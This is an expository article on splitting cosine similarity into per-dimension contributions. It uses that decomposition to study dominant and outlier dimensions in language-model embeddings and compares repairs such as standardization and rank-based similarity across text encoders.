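# Decomposing Cosine Similarity by Dimension to See What an Embedding Encodes

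## Cosine similarity as a sum of products, one per dimension

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model uses to represent an item, such as a word, sentence, image or user. The model learns these numbers from data, and items that resemble each other tend to get similar lists. Search engines and recommender systems compare the list for a query or user with the lists for many stored items, and return the items whose lists are closest. They usually measure closeness with cosine similarity, a score between −1 and 1.

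The score alone explains little. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out that two texts may score high because they mean the same thing, are loosely related, or happen to share words. They add that people who run such systems in sensitive fields may have to justify the results.

Cosine similarity is a sum of products, one for each dimension of the embedding. Sorting the products by size shows whether a high score comes from a handful of dimensions or from hundreds. Looking up the items with the highest values in the dimensions that contribute most then suggests what the model has encoded there. The products can be computed in one line of code, but interpreting them takes more care because rotating the coordinate axes can change their sizes without changing the score.

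### The contribution of one dimension

Each position in an embedding is a dimension, and the number at that position is the item's coordinate. Two coordinates specify a point on a plane. Embeddings commonly have 300 or 768 coordinates, which specify a point in a space that nobody can picture but that follows the same geometry. The embedding is a vector, an arrow from the origin to that point.

The dot product of two vectors u and v comes from multiplying them position by position and adding up the results. The length of a vector, written |u|, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths:

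cos(u, v) = (u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + … + u_d v_d) / (|u| |v|)

Here d is the number of dimensions. The score equals the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so it doesn't depend on their lengths. *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning* (2020) explains that the score is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions.

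Since the same two lengths divide every term, each dimension has a well-defined contribution:

c_i = u_i v_i / (|u| |v|), with c_1 + c_2 + … + c_d = cos(u, v)

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, use this definition to find which dimensions drive similarity in language models. *Word Embedding Dimension Reduction via Weakly-Supervised Feature Selection* (2024) uses the same products as features for predicting how similar two words are, so that a selection procedure can choose which dimensions to keep. In both cases, the products sum exactly to the cosine similarity.

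A contribution is large only if both items have large coordinates on the dimension, relative to the lengths of their vectors. It is positive when the coordinates have the same sign, even if both are negative, so two items with strongly negative coordinates on a dimension count as similar on it. When the signs differ, the contribution is negative and lowers the score.

Because negative contributions cancel positive ones, a dimension's share of the cosine (its contribution divided by the cosine) can exceed 100%. With contributions of 0.5 and −0.4, the cosine is 0.1 and the shares are 500% and −400%. The shares become more extreme as the cosine approaches zero, so for single pairs it is safer to report the contributions themselves.

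Two pairs of vectors can have the same cosine similarity but very different contributions from each dimension. The vectors (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.3, 0.3, −0.1) both have length one. Their contributions are 0.81, −0.09, 0.09 and −0.01, which sum to 0.80. The first dimension supplies 101% of the score, and the other three nearly cancel. The vectors (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) also have length one, and their contributions of 0.35, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.05 also sum to 0.80. Here the first and third dimensions supply most of the score in equal amounts, and no contribution is negative.

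### An effective number of dimensions

With four dimensions one can simply look. With 768 it helps to have a single figure for how concentrated the contributions are, and the effective number of dimensions is a convenient one:

effective number = (|c_1| + … + |c_d|)² / (c_1² + … + c_d²)

For the first pair, the absolute values sum to 1.00 and the squares sum to 0.6724, so the effective number is about 1.5. For the second pair, the sums are 0.80 and 0.25, so the effective number is about 2.6.

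The formula is old and has several names. Lopes (2012), in *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, recommends it as a stable replacement for counting a vector's nonzero entries. A plain count is useless for real data because hardly any entry is exactly zero. The ratio ranges from 1 to d, never exceeds the plain count, and equals k when exactly k entries are nonzero and all have the same size. It is close to k for a vector with k large entries and many tiny ones. *Information Flow in Interaction Networks* (2011) calls the same quantity the participation ratio.

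He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Effective Number of Nonzeros*, use another reasonable count, based on entropy. They turn the absolute values into proportions, compute their Shannon entropy in bits, and raise 2 to that power. They show that both counts belong to one family. On the two example pairs, the entropy version gives about 1.9 and 2.9 rather than 1.5 and 2.6, because it gives more weight to small terms. The order is the same, but because the values differ, a comparison between models has to use the same formula throughout.

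What the ratio measures also depends on which list goes into the formula. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) applies it to the coordinates of single embeddings that steer image generators and similar models, and reports about 18 out of 1,152 dimensions for a model called REPA and about 496 out of 1,024 for another, X-MDPT. Those figures describe how concentrated one item's embedding is, whereas the effective number of contributions describes a pair of items. Two items can have concentrated embeddings and still have nothing in common.

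The ratio does not depend on the signs of the contributions. A pair whose contributions are large but cancel can have a high effective number and a cosine of zero, so the effective number is informative only alongside the cosine.

What would count as "spread out"? The obvious answer is d, but the effective number reaches d only if every product has exactly the same size, and ordinary variation already rules that out. A better yardstick is a pair of vectors with no special dimensions at all, whose coordinates are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero. The vectors' lengths cancel out of the ratio. When d is large, the sum of absolute products is close to d times its average term, and likewise for the squares, so that

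effective number ≈ d × (mean of |XY|)² / (mean of X²Y²)

where X and Y are the coordinates of the two items on one dimension. Both averages are known for normal variables with variance one and correlation ρ, and for large d the cosine of the pair is close to ρ. *Discrete total variation under the multinomial, Part 4* (2026) has the formula for the first: (2/π) × (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ arcsin ρ). That is 2/π for unrelated vectors and 1 for identical ones. The second is 1 + 2ρ², which follows from the moments that Gaunt (2021), in *The basic distributional theory for the product of zero mean correlated normal random variables*, tabulates, and it rises from 1 to 3.

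Unrelated vectors therefore have an effective number of about 4/π² × d, or 0.4d, and identical vectors have d/3. The baseline changes little between these extremes, and is 0.32d at a cosine of 0.80. In a model with 768 dimensions, the effective number is roughly 311 for an unrelated pair, 246 for a pair at 0.80 and 256 for an item compared with itself. An effective number of 250 is therefore not a sign of concentration here, even though it is only a third of the dimensions.

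The effective number falls short of d because products of two bell-curve variables cluster near zero and have long tails, so chance alone produces many negligible terms and a few large ones. The d/3 figure can also be derived another way. *Random matrix analysis of localization properties of Gene co-expression network* (2010) notes that in a unit vector with N Gaussian entries, the fourth powers of the entries sum to about 3/N. For an item compared with itself, the effective number is 1 divided by that sum, which is about d/3 when N = d.

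Real embeddings can come close to this idealization. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) whitened 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors, using a linear transformation that makes the dimensions uncorrelated and gives each a variance of one. For independent Gaussian coordinates, the variance of a single contribution should be 1/d², so its inverse should be 90,000 when d = 300. They measured an inverse of 89,918 in 10,000 random pairs. Embeddings straight from a model are seldom so regular. If some dimensions have much larger values than others, every pair will look concentrated, so it is fairer to compare a pair's effective number with those of random pairs from the same model. The approximation also needs a large d. In four dimensions, a random vector compared with itself has an effective number closer to 2 than to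 4/3, so the figures of 1.5 and 2.6 above do little more than illustrate the arithmetic.

### One pair, the average pair, and differences between pairs

The contributions described so far show which dimensions make one pair of items similar. Researchers often want to study a whole collection, where "dominate" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A dimension can raise the average similarity, or it can make similarity vary from pair to pair.

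How much each dimension matters depends on whether we are explaining one pair's cosine, the average cosine, or the differences between pairs. Suppose half the items in a collection have the embedding (0.71, 0.71) and half have (0.71, −0.71), where the components are rounded and each embedding has length 1. Two items with the same embedding have contributions of 0.5 and 0.5, so their cosine is 1 and the two dimensions matter equally. Two items with different embeddings have contributions of 0.5 and −0.5, so their cosine is 0. Over random pairs, the average cosine is 0.5, and all of it comes from the first dimension because the second dimension's contributions cancel. But the first dimension adds the same 0.5 to every pair, so only the second distinguishes similar pairs from dissimilar ones.

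Timkey and van Schijndel average each dimension's contribution over a sample of random pairs. These means sum to the average cosine similarity of the pairs, which is a common measure of anisotropy (the uneven spread of embeddings over directions). If the two items of a pair are drawn independently and all embeddings are scaled to length one, the mean contribution of dimension i is m_i squared, where m_i is the mean coordinate on that dimension. A dimension therefore never lowers the average similarity, and it raises it more the further its mean is from zero.

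The variance of the cosine across pairs equals the sum, over dimensions, of the covariance between c_i and the cosine. A dimension with a constant contribution adds nothing to this sum, however large the constant, because its covariance is zero. Timkey and van Schijndel study the same variation by removing the one, three or five dimensions with the largest mean contributions, recomputing the cosine for every pair, and squaring the correlation between the old and new scores. A value near 1 means that the remaining dimensions rank the pairs much as before. Because they choose the dimensions by mean contribution, the test can miss one with a mean of zero and a very large variance, even though they note that such a dimension could drive the variation.

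Their procedure is a form of ablation, setting a dimension to zero or removing it to see what changes. Ablation also shortens the vectors, so it is not the same as subtracting the dimension's contribution from the cosine. Removing the first dimension lowers the first example pair's cosine from 0.80 to −0.05. In the second pair, the first dimension contributes 0.35 of the 0.80, so subtraction would leave 0.45, but the recomputed cosine is 0.73. The other dimensions are similar enough to keep most of the score once the vectors are rescaled to length one.

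*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses the participation ratio in its more usual form, on the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which are the variances of a collection along its principal directions. The result describes the spread of the whole dataset, not any single pair. For embeddings of length one with a mean of zero, it equals one divided by the variance of the cosine similarity between random pairs. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest reading this inverse variance as an effective dimensionality, and in their whitened 300-dimensional vectors it was about 310.

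All of these quantities describe the similarity score, not whether an embedding contains a given piece of information, such as a word's part of speech. The standard test for that is a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from an embedding. A probe can depend on a dimension that contributes almost nothing to cosine similarity.

### The same vectors on other axes

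Coordinates are measured along a set of perpendicular axes, and nothing in the geometry of two vectors favors one set over another. Rotating the axes changes the vectors' coordinates but not the cosine between them.

The proof is short. A matrix R describes a rotation if its transpose undoes it, so that RᵀR is the identity matrix. (This definition also admits mirror images, which make no difference to the argument.) After the rotation the vectors are Ru and Rv, and their dot product is

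(Ru)·(Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = uᵀv = u·v

Setting v equal to u shows that lengths stay the same too. Since the dot product and both lengths are unchanged, so is the cosine. The separate products can change, however, because each new coordinate mixes all the old ones. A product on a new axis therefore includes cross terms that were in none of the old products, such as the first coordinate of u times the third coordinate of v. For instance, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have contributions of 0.8 and 0. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees changes the contributions to about 0.1 and 0.7.

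Stretching a single dimension is another matter, since that alters the cosine itself, a freedom that causes trouble in recommender embeddings.

Rotating the axes can put the whole cosine into one dimension's product. For any two unit vectors u and v with cosine c, if the first axis lies along u and the second is at right angles to it in the plane containing both vectors, then u is (1, 0, …, 0) and v is (c, √(1 − c²), 0, …, 0). The first product is c and the rest are zero.

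These coordinates depend only on c. Any two pairs of vectors with the same cosine and the same number of dimensions therefore have identical coordinates when each pair is measured along its own convenient axes, and a rotation takes one pair to the other. The two worked examples are thus the same pair of vectors measured along different axes, even though the cosine comes entirely from one dimension in one example and is split between two in the other.

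A more symmetrical choice puts two of the axes along u + v and u − v, which are perpendicular because u and v have equal length. The coordinates of u are then √((1 + c)/2) and √((1 − c)/2), and those of v are the same except that the second is negative. The only nonzero products are (1 + c)/2 and −(1 − c)/2. The first is the largest contribution a single dimension can make to this pair's cosine on any axes. At a cosine of 0.80, the two products are 0.9 and −0.1.

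At the opposite extreme, some choices of axes give every dimension the same contribution, c/d. *Simultaneous hollowisation, joint numerical range, and stabilization by noise* (Damm and Faßbender, 2019) proves that any square matrix of real numbers can be rotated so that all its diagonal entries are equal. *Zeroing Diagonals, Conjugate Hollowization, and Characterizing Nondefinite Operators* (2025) gives their common value as the sum of the diagonal divided by the number of entries on it. The matrix uvᵀ has u_i v_j in row i and column j, so its diagonal holds the d products u_i v_i, which sum to c. Some rotation therefore makes each product equal to c/d.

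In outline, the proof of the theorem builds the new axes one at a time. Subtracting c/d from each diagonal entry makes the diagonal sum to zero. Unless the entries are all zero, some are now positive and some negative. As a direction turns gradually from an axis with a positive entry toward one with a negative entry, its value must pass through zero, and the direction where this happens becomes the first new axis. The rest of the diagonal still sums to zero, so the same step can be repeated on the remaining dimensions until none is left. Adding c/d back then makes all the diagonal entries equal.

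In four dimensions the possibilities for a single pair with cosine 0.80 include these:

| Axes | First vector | Second vector | Contributions | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis along the first vector | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 |
| Along the sum and the difference | (0.95, 0.32, 0, 0) | (0.95, −0.32, 0, 0) | 0.9, −0.1, 0, 0 | 1.2 |
| First worked example | (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.9, −0.3, 0.3, −0.1) | 0.81, −0.09, 0.09, −0.01 | 1.5 |
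| Second worked example | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.35, 0.05, 0.35, 0.05 | 2.6 |
| Equal contributions | (0.63, 0.63, 0.32, 0.32) | (0.32, 0.32, 0.63, 0.63) | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 4.0 |

Almost any set of contributions between these extremes is also possible. By the Schur–Horn theorem, a result on the diagonals of symmetric matrices, some set of axes gives a chosen list of d contributions if the list sums to c and its positive entries sum to at most (1 + c)/2.

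The contributions can still be informative, because a rotation has to apply to the whole collection at once, and axes that suit one pair will generally not suit the next. Damm and Faßbender show a result for two matrices which, applied to embeddings, means that one rotation can make all contributions equal for one pair and all but two equal for another. There is no such guarantee in general for larger sets of pairs. If the axes were fixed in advance and the same few dimensions contribute most in thousands of varied pairs, that pattern did not come from choosing the axes to suit one pair.

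But averages also depend on the choice of axes. If the first axis points along the mean of the unit-length embeddings, that dimension accounts for all of the average similarity, while a different rotation can divide it equally among all d dimensions. Of the figures above, only those computed from the cosine or from the covariance eigenvalues stay the same under rotation, and they do not identify any coordinate as important.

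Whether a similarity comes from few or many dimensions therefore depends on the axes as well as on the pair or collection of embeddings, so interpreting it requires a reason to prefer those axes. There is no reason to prefer the stored axes if a model's training and later use involve embeddings only through dot products, because rotating all the embeddings together changes no output. In other models, later computations treat the coordinates one at a time. The language models that Timkey and van Schijndel examined have layer normalization, which multiplies each dimension by its own learned factor, so the stored axes are part of how those models work. Axes can also be chosen so that people can interpret them, as Yamagiwa and colleagues do for word vectors.

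## BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet: similarity carried by one to five dimensions

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token an embedding, which it revises over a series of layers to reflect the surrounding text. In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh found that in the last layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the embeddings of almost any two randomly chosen words had a cosine similarity close to 1. Taken at face value, this would mean that the model barely distinguished between words by that layer, which is hard to reconcile with how well it predicted text.

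To find the cause, Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine into each dimension's contribution. A few of the 768 dimensions, often one to three, accounted for most of the similarity.

### The average similarity of random tokens

The study covered four models with 12 layers each. BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in hidden words, while GPT-2 and XLNet predict words one after another. For comparison, the study also included Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give a word the same 300 numbers wherever it occurs. It ran 85,000 tokens from random English Wikipedia articles through the models in passages of 128 tokens, drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens, and averaged each dimension's contribution to cosine similarity over the pairs.

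In XLNet, a single dimension supplied 99.0% of the average cosine in layer 10 and 99.6% in layer 11. If all dimensions contributed equally, each would supply 0.13%. BERT's most lopsided layer was also layer 11, where one dimension supplied 88%. In layer 11 of GPT-2, three dimensions supplied about 27% each. The effective number of dimensions, calculated from these average contributions, is 1.0 for layer 11 of XLNet, 1.3 for layer 11 of BERT and 1.7 for the last layer of GPT-2.

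In the older word vectors, the top dimension accounted for much less of the average cosine similarity, 3.1% in Word2Vec and 10.5% in GloVe. The averages were also low, at 0.13 and 0.10. GloVe's top dimension therefore added about 0.01 to the average cosine, compared with 0.98 for XLNet's.

Dominant dimensions like XLNet's have coordinates far from zero for almost every token. In XLNet's final layer, the dominant dimension has a mean of 180, while the other coordinates average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. A token vector with a coordinate of 180 in that dimension and ordinary values elsewhere has nearly 99% of its squared length there. It points almost exactly along that axis, as do most other token vectors. The top dimension's share grows with depth, from 4% in layer 2 to 41% in layer 4 and 91% in layer 6.

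After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top five dimensions, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Ethayarajh had also found that in the later layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, two occurrences of the same word seemed no more alike than two random tokens. Without the five dimensions, occurrences of the same word were clearly more alike than random tokens.

### Dimensions that decide which pairs look similar

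As in the earlier two-dimensional example, a dominant dimension does no harm if it is the same for every item. Suppose that every embedding, scaled to length one, has the same coordinate a on the dominant dimension. The cosine C of any pair then depends in a simple way on C′, the cosine recomputed without that dimension:

C = a² + (1 − a²) C′

If a² is 0.9, pairs with C′ of 0 and 0.5 get overall scores C of 0.90 and 0.95. The scores are closer together and nearer to 1, but their order is unchanged and C correlates perfectly with C′.

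Now suppose the coordinate is 0.95 for three-quarters of the items and −0.95 for the rest, independently of the other dimensions. Pairs with matching signs score about 0.9 and the others about −0.9, and the remaining dimensions can change either score by only 0.1. The dimension's average contribution falls from 0.9 to about 0.23, but it now almost entirely determines which pairs look similar. If C′ has a standard deviation of 0.2 across pairs, the squared correlation r² between C and C′ is about 0.0005.

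Timkey and van Schijndel's removal test makes the same comparison on the real models: a constant dimension passes, with an r² near 1, and a highly variable one fails. Their results for the last two layers were:

| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Share of top dimension | r² after removing one | r² after removing three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
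| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT | 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa | 11 | 0.696 | 66.6% | 0.591 | 0.319 |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet | 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Word2Vec | – | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | – | 0.104 | 10.5% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

A dimension's share of the average cosine similarity doesn't determine how much removing it changes the scores. In the final layer, the top dimension contributes 76% of the average in GPT-2 and 69% in BERT. Removing it largely preserves the pattern of GPT-2's scores but changes BERT's almost completely, so GPT-2's top dimension behaves much more like a constant added to every score. In layer 11 of BERT and layer 12 of XLNet, the scores computed without the top dimension explain less than 5% of the variance in the original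 scores.

In every layer of all four transformers, the published figures for removing five dimensions match those for removing three to the third decimal, which is not the case for Word2Vec or GloVe. This looks like an error in the tables. The evidence on rankings is therefore firm for one and three dimensions, but I would put little weight on the figures for five.

### Periods, first positions and predictions

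Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of each layer's highest-variance dimension over 10,000 tokens to see what affects the dominant dimensions. In all four models, the values depended heavily on whether the token was a period or came first in the passage. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the first tokens of two passages had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the words were. For tokens in other positions, the average was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa.

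A small minority of unusual pairs may account for part of the drop in r² in the removal test, because a correlation gives extra weight to extreme values. One token in 128 is a first token, so about 1.6% of random pairs include one. Repeating the test without first tokens and periods would show how much of the drop these pairs explain.

They also tested whether the model relies on the same dimensions as the cosine. They set each dimension in the last four layers to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the model's predicted word probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). If the cosine reflected what the model uses, zeroing the dimensions that dominate it should have changed the predictions most.

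In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity hardly changed the models' predictions. The mismatch between share of the cosine and effect on predictions was milder in BERT. Dominant dimensions often had more effect than ordinary ones, but far less than their share of the cosine would suggest.

### Standardization as a repair

If a few dimensions dominate the cosine because of their large means and variances, the obvious remedy is standardization, which subtracts each dimension's mean over a dataset and divides by its standard deviation. Unlike a rotation, standardization changes the cosine, and the result depends on the dataset used to compute the means and standard deviations.

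Timkey and van Schijndel measured the rank correlation, at each layer, between the repaired scores and human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs from four datasets. The raters had judged words without context, so the researchers averaged each word's embeddings over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. Standardization raised the correlation almost everywhere except in the early layers of BERT, and was the most successful of the repairs they tried.

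Subtracting the mean alone also helped, except in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary too much for this to be enough. All-but-the-top, which subtracts the mean and then deletes the directions of greatest variance (here, seven), failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing coordinates by their ranks helped in every layer of every model, though often less than standardization did. Earlier researchers had concluded from the final layers' poor scores that these layers discard general word meaning in favor of the training task. After standardization, the final layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, so they had retained that information.

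*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) scores a language model's concept representations with both cosine similarity and rank correlation. Switching to rank correlation raised agreement with human ratings from 0.705 to 0.771 on SimLex-999, a dataset of word similarity, and from 0.668 to 0.755 on MTurk-771, which mostly measures relatedness.

Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, standardized embeddings from the same four models. They too saw gains in most layers and none in the lower layers of BERT, using a mix of word-similarity and analogy tests. But they found a sudden drop in the last two layers of RoBERTa, where Timkey and van Schijndel had reported an improvement. They suggest that values in those layers vary so little that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies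 noise. The different mix of tests may also contribute to the disagreement.

Standardization can also help with tasks that don't use cosine similarity. When Sajjad and colleagues trained a classifier on XLNet's last layer to judge whether a sentence answers a question, standardization raised its score from 66.6 to 82.2. Sentiment classification changed by less than one point. They also warn that a dimension's variance can indicate its importance to the model, and standardization removes that information.

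The effect of standardization varies a lot by model and measurement. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024), similarities before and after standardization had rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98 in most comparisons, but only 0.65 for LLaMA2 on one set of English sentences. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) reports both raw and standardized results as a check. Standardization lowers its measure of how strongly part of speech shapes the embeddings from 0.124 to 0.086 in Pythia 1.4B, but only from 0.051 to 0.050 in a BabyLM model of similar size.

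Standardization also doesn't fully remove the effect of a dimension that is huge for a few tokens and negligible for the rest. For example, if a dimension is zero except at the first of every 128 tokens, standardization gives those first tokens a coordinate of √127, or about 11.3, however large the original value was, and gives all other tokens −0.09. If the other 767 coordinates have a typical size of 1, this dimension alone adds about 0.14 to the cosine of two first tokens.

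### What the dominant dimensions do

The 2021 ablations suggested that dimensions could dominate similarity while having little effect on the model's behavior. *BERT Busters* (2021), however, showed that disabling a few outlier dimensions, which involves less than 0.0001% of a model's parameters, badly disrupts BERT and its relatives. The effect on GPT-2 and XLNet varied.

*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) replicated this on BERT models already trained for particular tasks. Disabling two outlier dimensions in all 12 layers cut accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Disabling two random dimensions made no difference. Some loss is expected by definition, because a dimension counts as an outlier only if removing it does at least five times the usual damage, but the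 size of this loss is still striking.

The two sets of results are compatible because the interventions differ. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a dimension in one late layer, whereas Puccetti and colleagues disabled it throughout the network. Removing one of the two BERT dimensions did the most damage in layers 4 to 6, which the earlier ablations did not cover. Puccetti and colleagues also note that a model can recover fully if it loses these dimensions before its task training.

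They also found that the size of a token's coordinate on these dimensions correlates with how often the token appeared in the training data. Attention is the step in which a transformer moves information between tokens. Disabling the dimensions erased a pattern in which most tokens' attention goes to punctuation and BERT's special markers. This fits the sensitivity to periods that Timkey and van Schijndel saw.

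To test whether frequency is a cause, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from scratch. In two of them, removing a single dimension lowered accuracy by as much as 13 and 32 points. For the third, they replaced half the occurrences of common tokens with rare ones, and the largest drop was 2.4 points. But the scrambled text also produced a weaker model, so the smaller drop may not be due to token frequency alone.

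Some of these large values work as constants. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA2-7B has up to four enormous coordinates per passage, in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and the first period or line break. The largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. Setting the four to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text and cut its average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their usual values changed almost nothing. They carry almost no information about the particular text, but the model depends on them because they draw attention toward those tokens, which adds a fixed term to later calculations.

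Sun and colleagues found the same thing at the first token in GPT-2. These values usually shrink in the last few layers, when few attention steps remain for them to influence. That may be why zeroing dimensions there had so little effect in 2021. In two LLaMA2 models, Sun and colleagues also found a different kind of outlier, dimensions that are large for many tokens. None of these were dimensions where massive activations occurred.

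Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied dimensions of this more widespread type in the last layer of eight newer models. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median size ranked in the top 1% of all values in the layer, and found between 4 and 38 per model. Zeroing these outliers cut next-word accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B and from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

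Like the decomposition of cosine similarity, their explanation splits a dot product into contributions from each dimension. A language model scores each candidate word by the dot product of the last-layer embedding with a stored vector for that word. When Pythia-12B predicted "the", its 36 outlier dimensions contributed about as much to the word's score as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. They also raised the score of "the" when the model correctly predicted a rarer word such as "States", so the other dimensions had to outweigh them. In effect, the outlier dimensions make common words the default prediction, and the other dimensions correct it.

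Five of the eight models worked this way. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, zeroing the outliers lowered performance by less than half a point, similar to what Timkey and van Schijndel had found for GPT-2 and XLNet. Puccetti and colleagues reported that removing outliers from BERT made it predict common words more often, which is the opposite of what happens in Pythia. Macocco and colleagues think model type and different definitions of an outlier may explain the conflict. Either way, the 2021 conclusion does not hold for last layers in general.

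A large coordinate can also affect the others. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides an embedding by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. One very large coordinate makes the divisor large, which shrinks the rest. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models use certain dimensions for this purpose, and finds such dimensions in Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. Capping coordinates at 100 during training made training fail. Giving a model a separate mechanism for rescaling reduced its largest values from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved its predictions.

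In one of their models, the learned weight for the dominant dimension was as low as 0.004, while most weights were close to 1. Suppose one coordinate is 100 times the size of each of 767 others. It accounts for 93% of the squared length before normalization, but only 0.02% after a weight of 0.004 is applied. The cosine similarity of the raw embeddings would then depend mainly on a dimension that has almost no direct influence on the next step, though it is still needed to set the scale of the other dimensions.

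Newer models may also be less dominated by a few dimensions than XLNet was. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest dimension holds about 9% of the total variance on average, and the top five about 19%. Variance excludes each dimension's mean, so these figures would not reveal a dimension with a large constant value. They also do not measure whether dominant dimensions make similarity scores worse in practice, which a 2026 comparison of nineteen text encoders examined directly.

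## Nineteen text encoders in 2026: when a dominant dimension harms cosine similarity

Searching or comparing texts usually requires one embedding per sentence or passage. A text encoder produces it, often by averaging the token embeddings or using the last token's. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested nineteen encoders to find out when dominant dimensions make cosine similarity a poor way to compare these embeddings. Dominant dimensions rarely cause this problem in encoders trained to compare texts. With plain language models, formulas that limit the influence of any single coordinate usually rank sentence pairs better than cosine does.

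The encoders have between 22 million and 7 billion parameters, and the newest date from 2024. Ten went through contrastive training, which raises the cosine similarity of texts that belong together and lowers it for texts that don't. The other nine are plain language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and Mistral-7B.

Parupudi compared nineteen similarity formulas with no parameters to fit, including cosine. The seven datasets contain pairs of short texts, mostly in English. Three have graded human ratings of similarity, two record whether the texts are paraphrases, and two record whether one sentence follows from the other. The main measure of success is the Spearman correlation between a formula's scores and the known answers. This correlation depends only on how the pairs rank, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

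### The share of variance in one dimension

The study's diagnostic is the share of total variance held by the most variable dimension:

share = largest Var(x_i) / (Var(x_1) + Var(x_2) + … + Var(x_d))

Here Var(x_i) is the variance of coordinate i over all the texts in the datasets. The share describes the whole collection, whereas a contribution is specific to one pair. The share also ignores each dimension's mean, so a dimension with a large constant value has a share of zero even though it contributes to every cosine.

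A dimension with a modest share of the embeddings' variance can account for most of the variance in cosine similarity. If embeddings have length one, a mean of zero and uncorrelated dimensions, each dimension adds the square of its variance share to the variance of the cosine across random pairs. If one of 768 dimensions has a larger share and the others split the rest equally, that dimension supplies 7% of the cosine's variance when its share is 0.01, 90% when it is 0.1, and 99.7% when it is 0.41. Real embeddings seldom have a mean of zero, so these figures are only a rough guide.

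Parupudi counts an encoder as concentrated if its share is above 0.01. That cut-off falls in a gap between BERT, at 0.015, and the next encoders, at 0.005. Some of the nineteen are:

| Encoder | Contrastive training | Share of top dimension | Mean cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 0.411 | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 0.150 | 0.572 |
| ELECTRA | no | 0.101 | 0.907 |
| RoBERTa | no | 0.084 | 0.954 |
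| E5-Mistral | yes | 0.026 | 0.406 |
| BERT | no | 0.015 | 0.549 |
| Multilingual BERT | no | 0.005 | 0.445 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | yes | 0.005 | 0.415 |
| all-mpnet | yes | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| E5-large | yes | 0.002 | 0.696 |
| BGE-large | yes | 0.002 | 0.308 |

### Where other formulas beat cosine

On the ten well-spread encoders, replacing cosine with the best of five other formulas for each encoder and dataset raised the average Spearman correlation by 0.001, from 0.602. On the nine concentrated encoders, it raised the average by 0.055, from 0.324. Choosing the best formula after seeing the results slightly inflates these gains. That probably explains the whole 0.001, since none of the five formulas beats cosine on average in the well-spread group. It hardly matters in the concentrated group, because replacing cosine with rank correlation alone gained 0.053.

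The gain for concentrated encoders ranged from 0.030 to 0.087 across the seven datasets, but it doesn't make a plain language model a good encoder. On STS-B, a standard set of rated sentence pairs, the concentrated encoders averaged 0.479 with cosine and 0.566 with the best alternative, while the well-spread ones averaged 0.857 with cosine.

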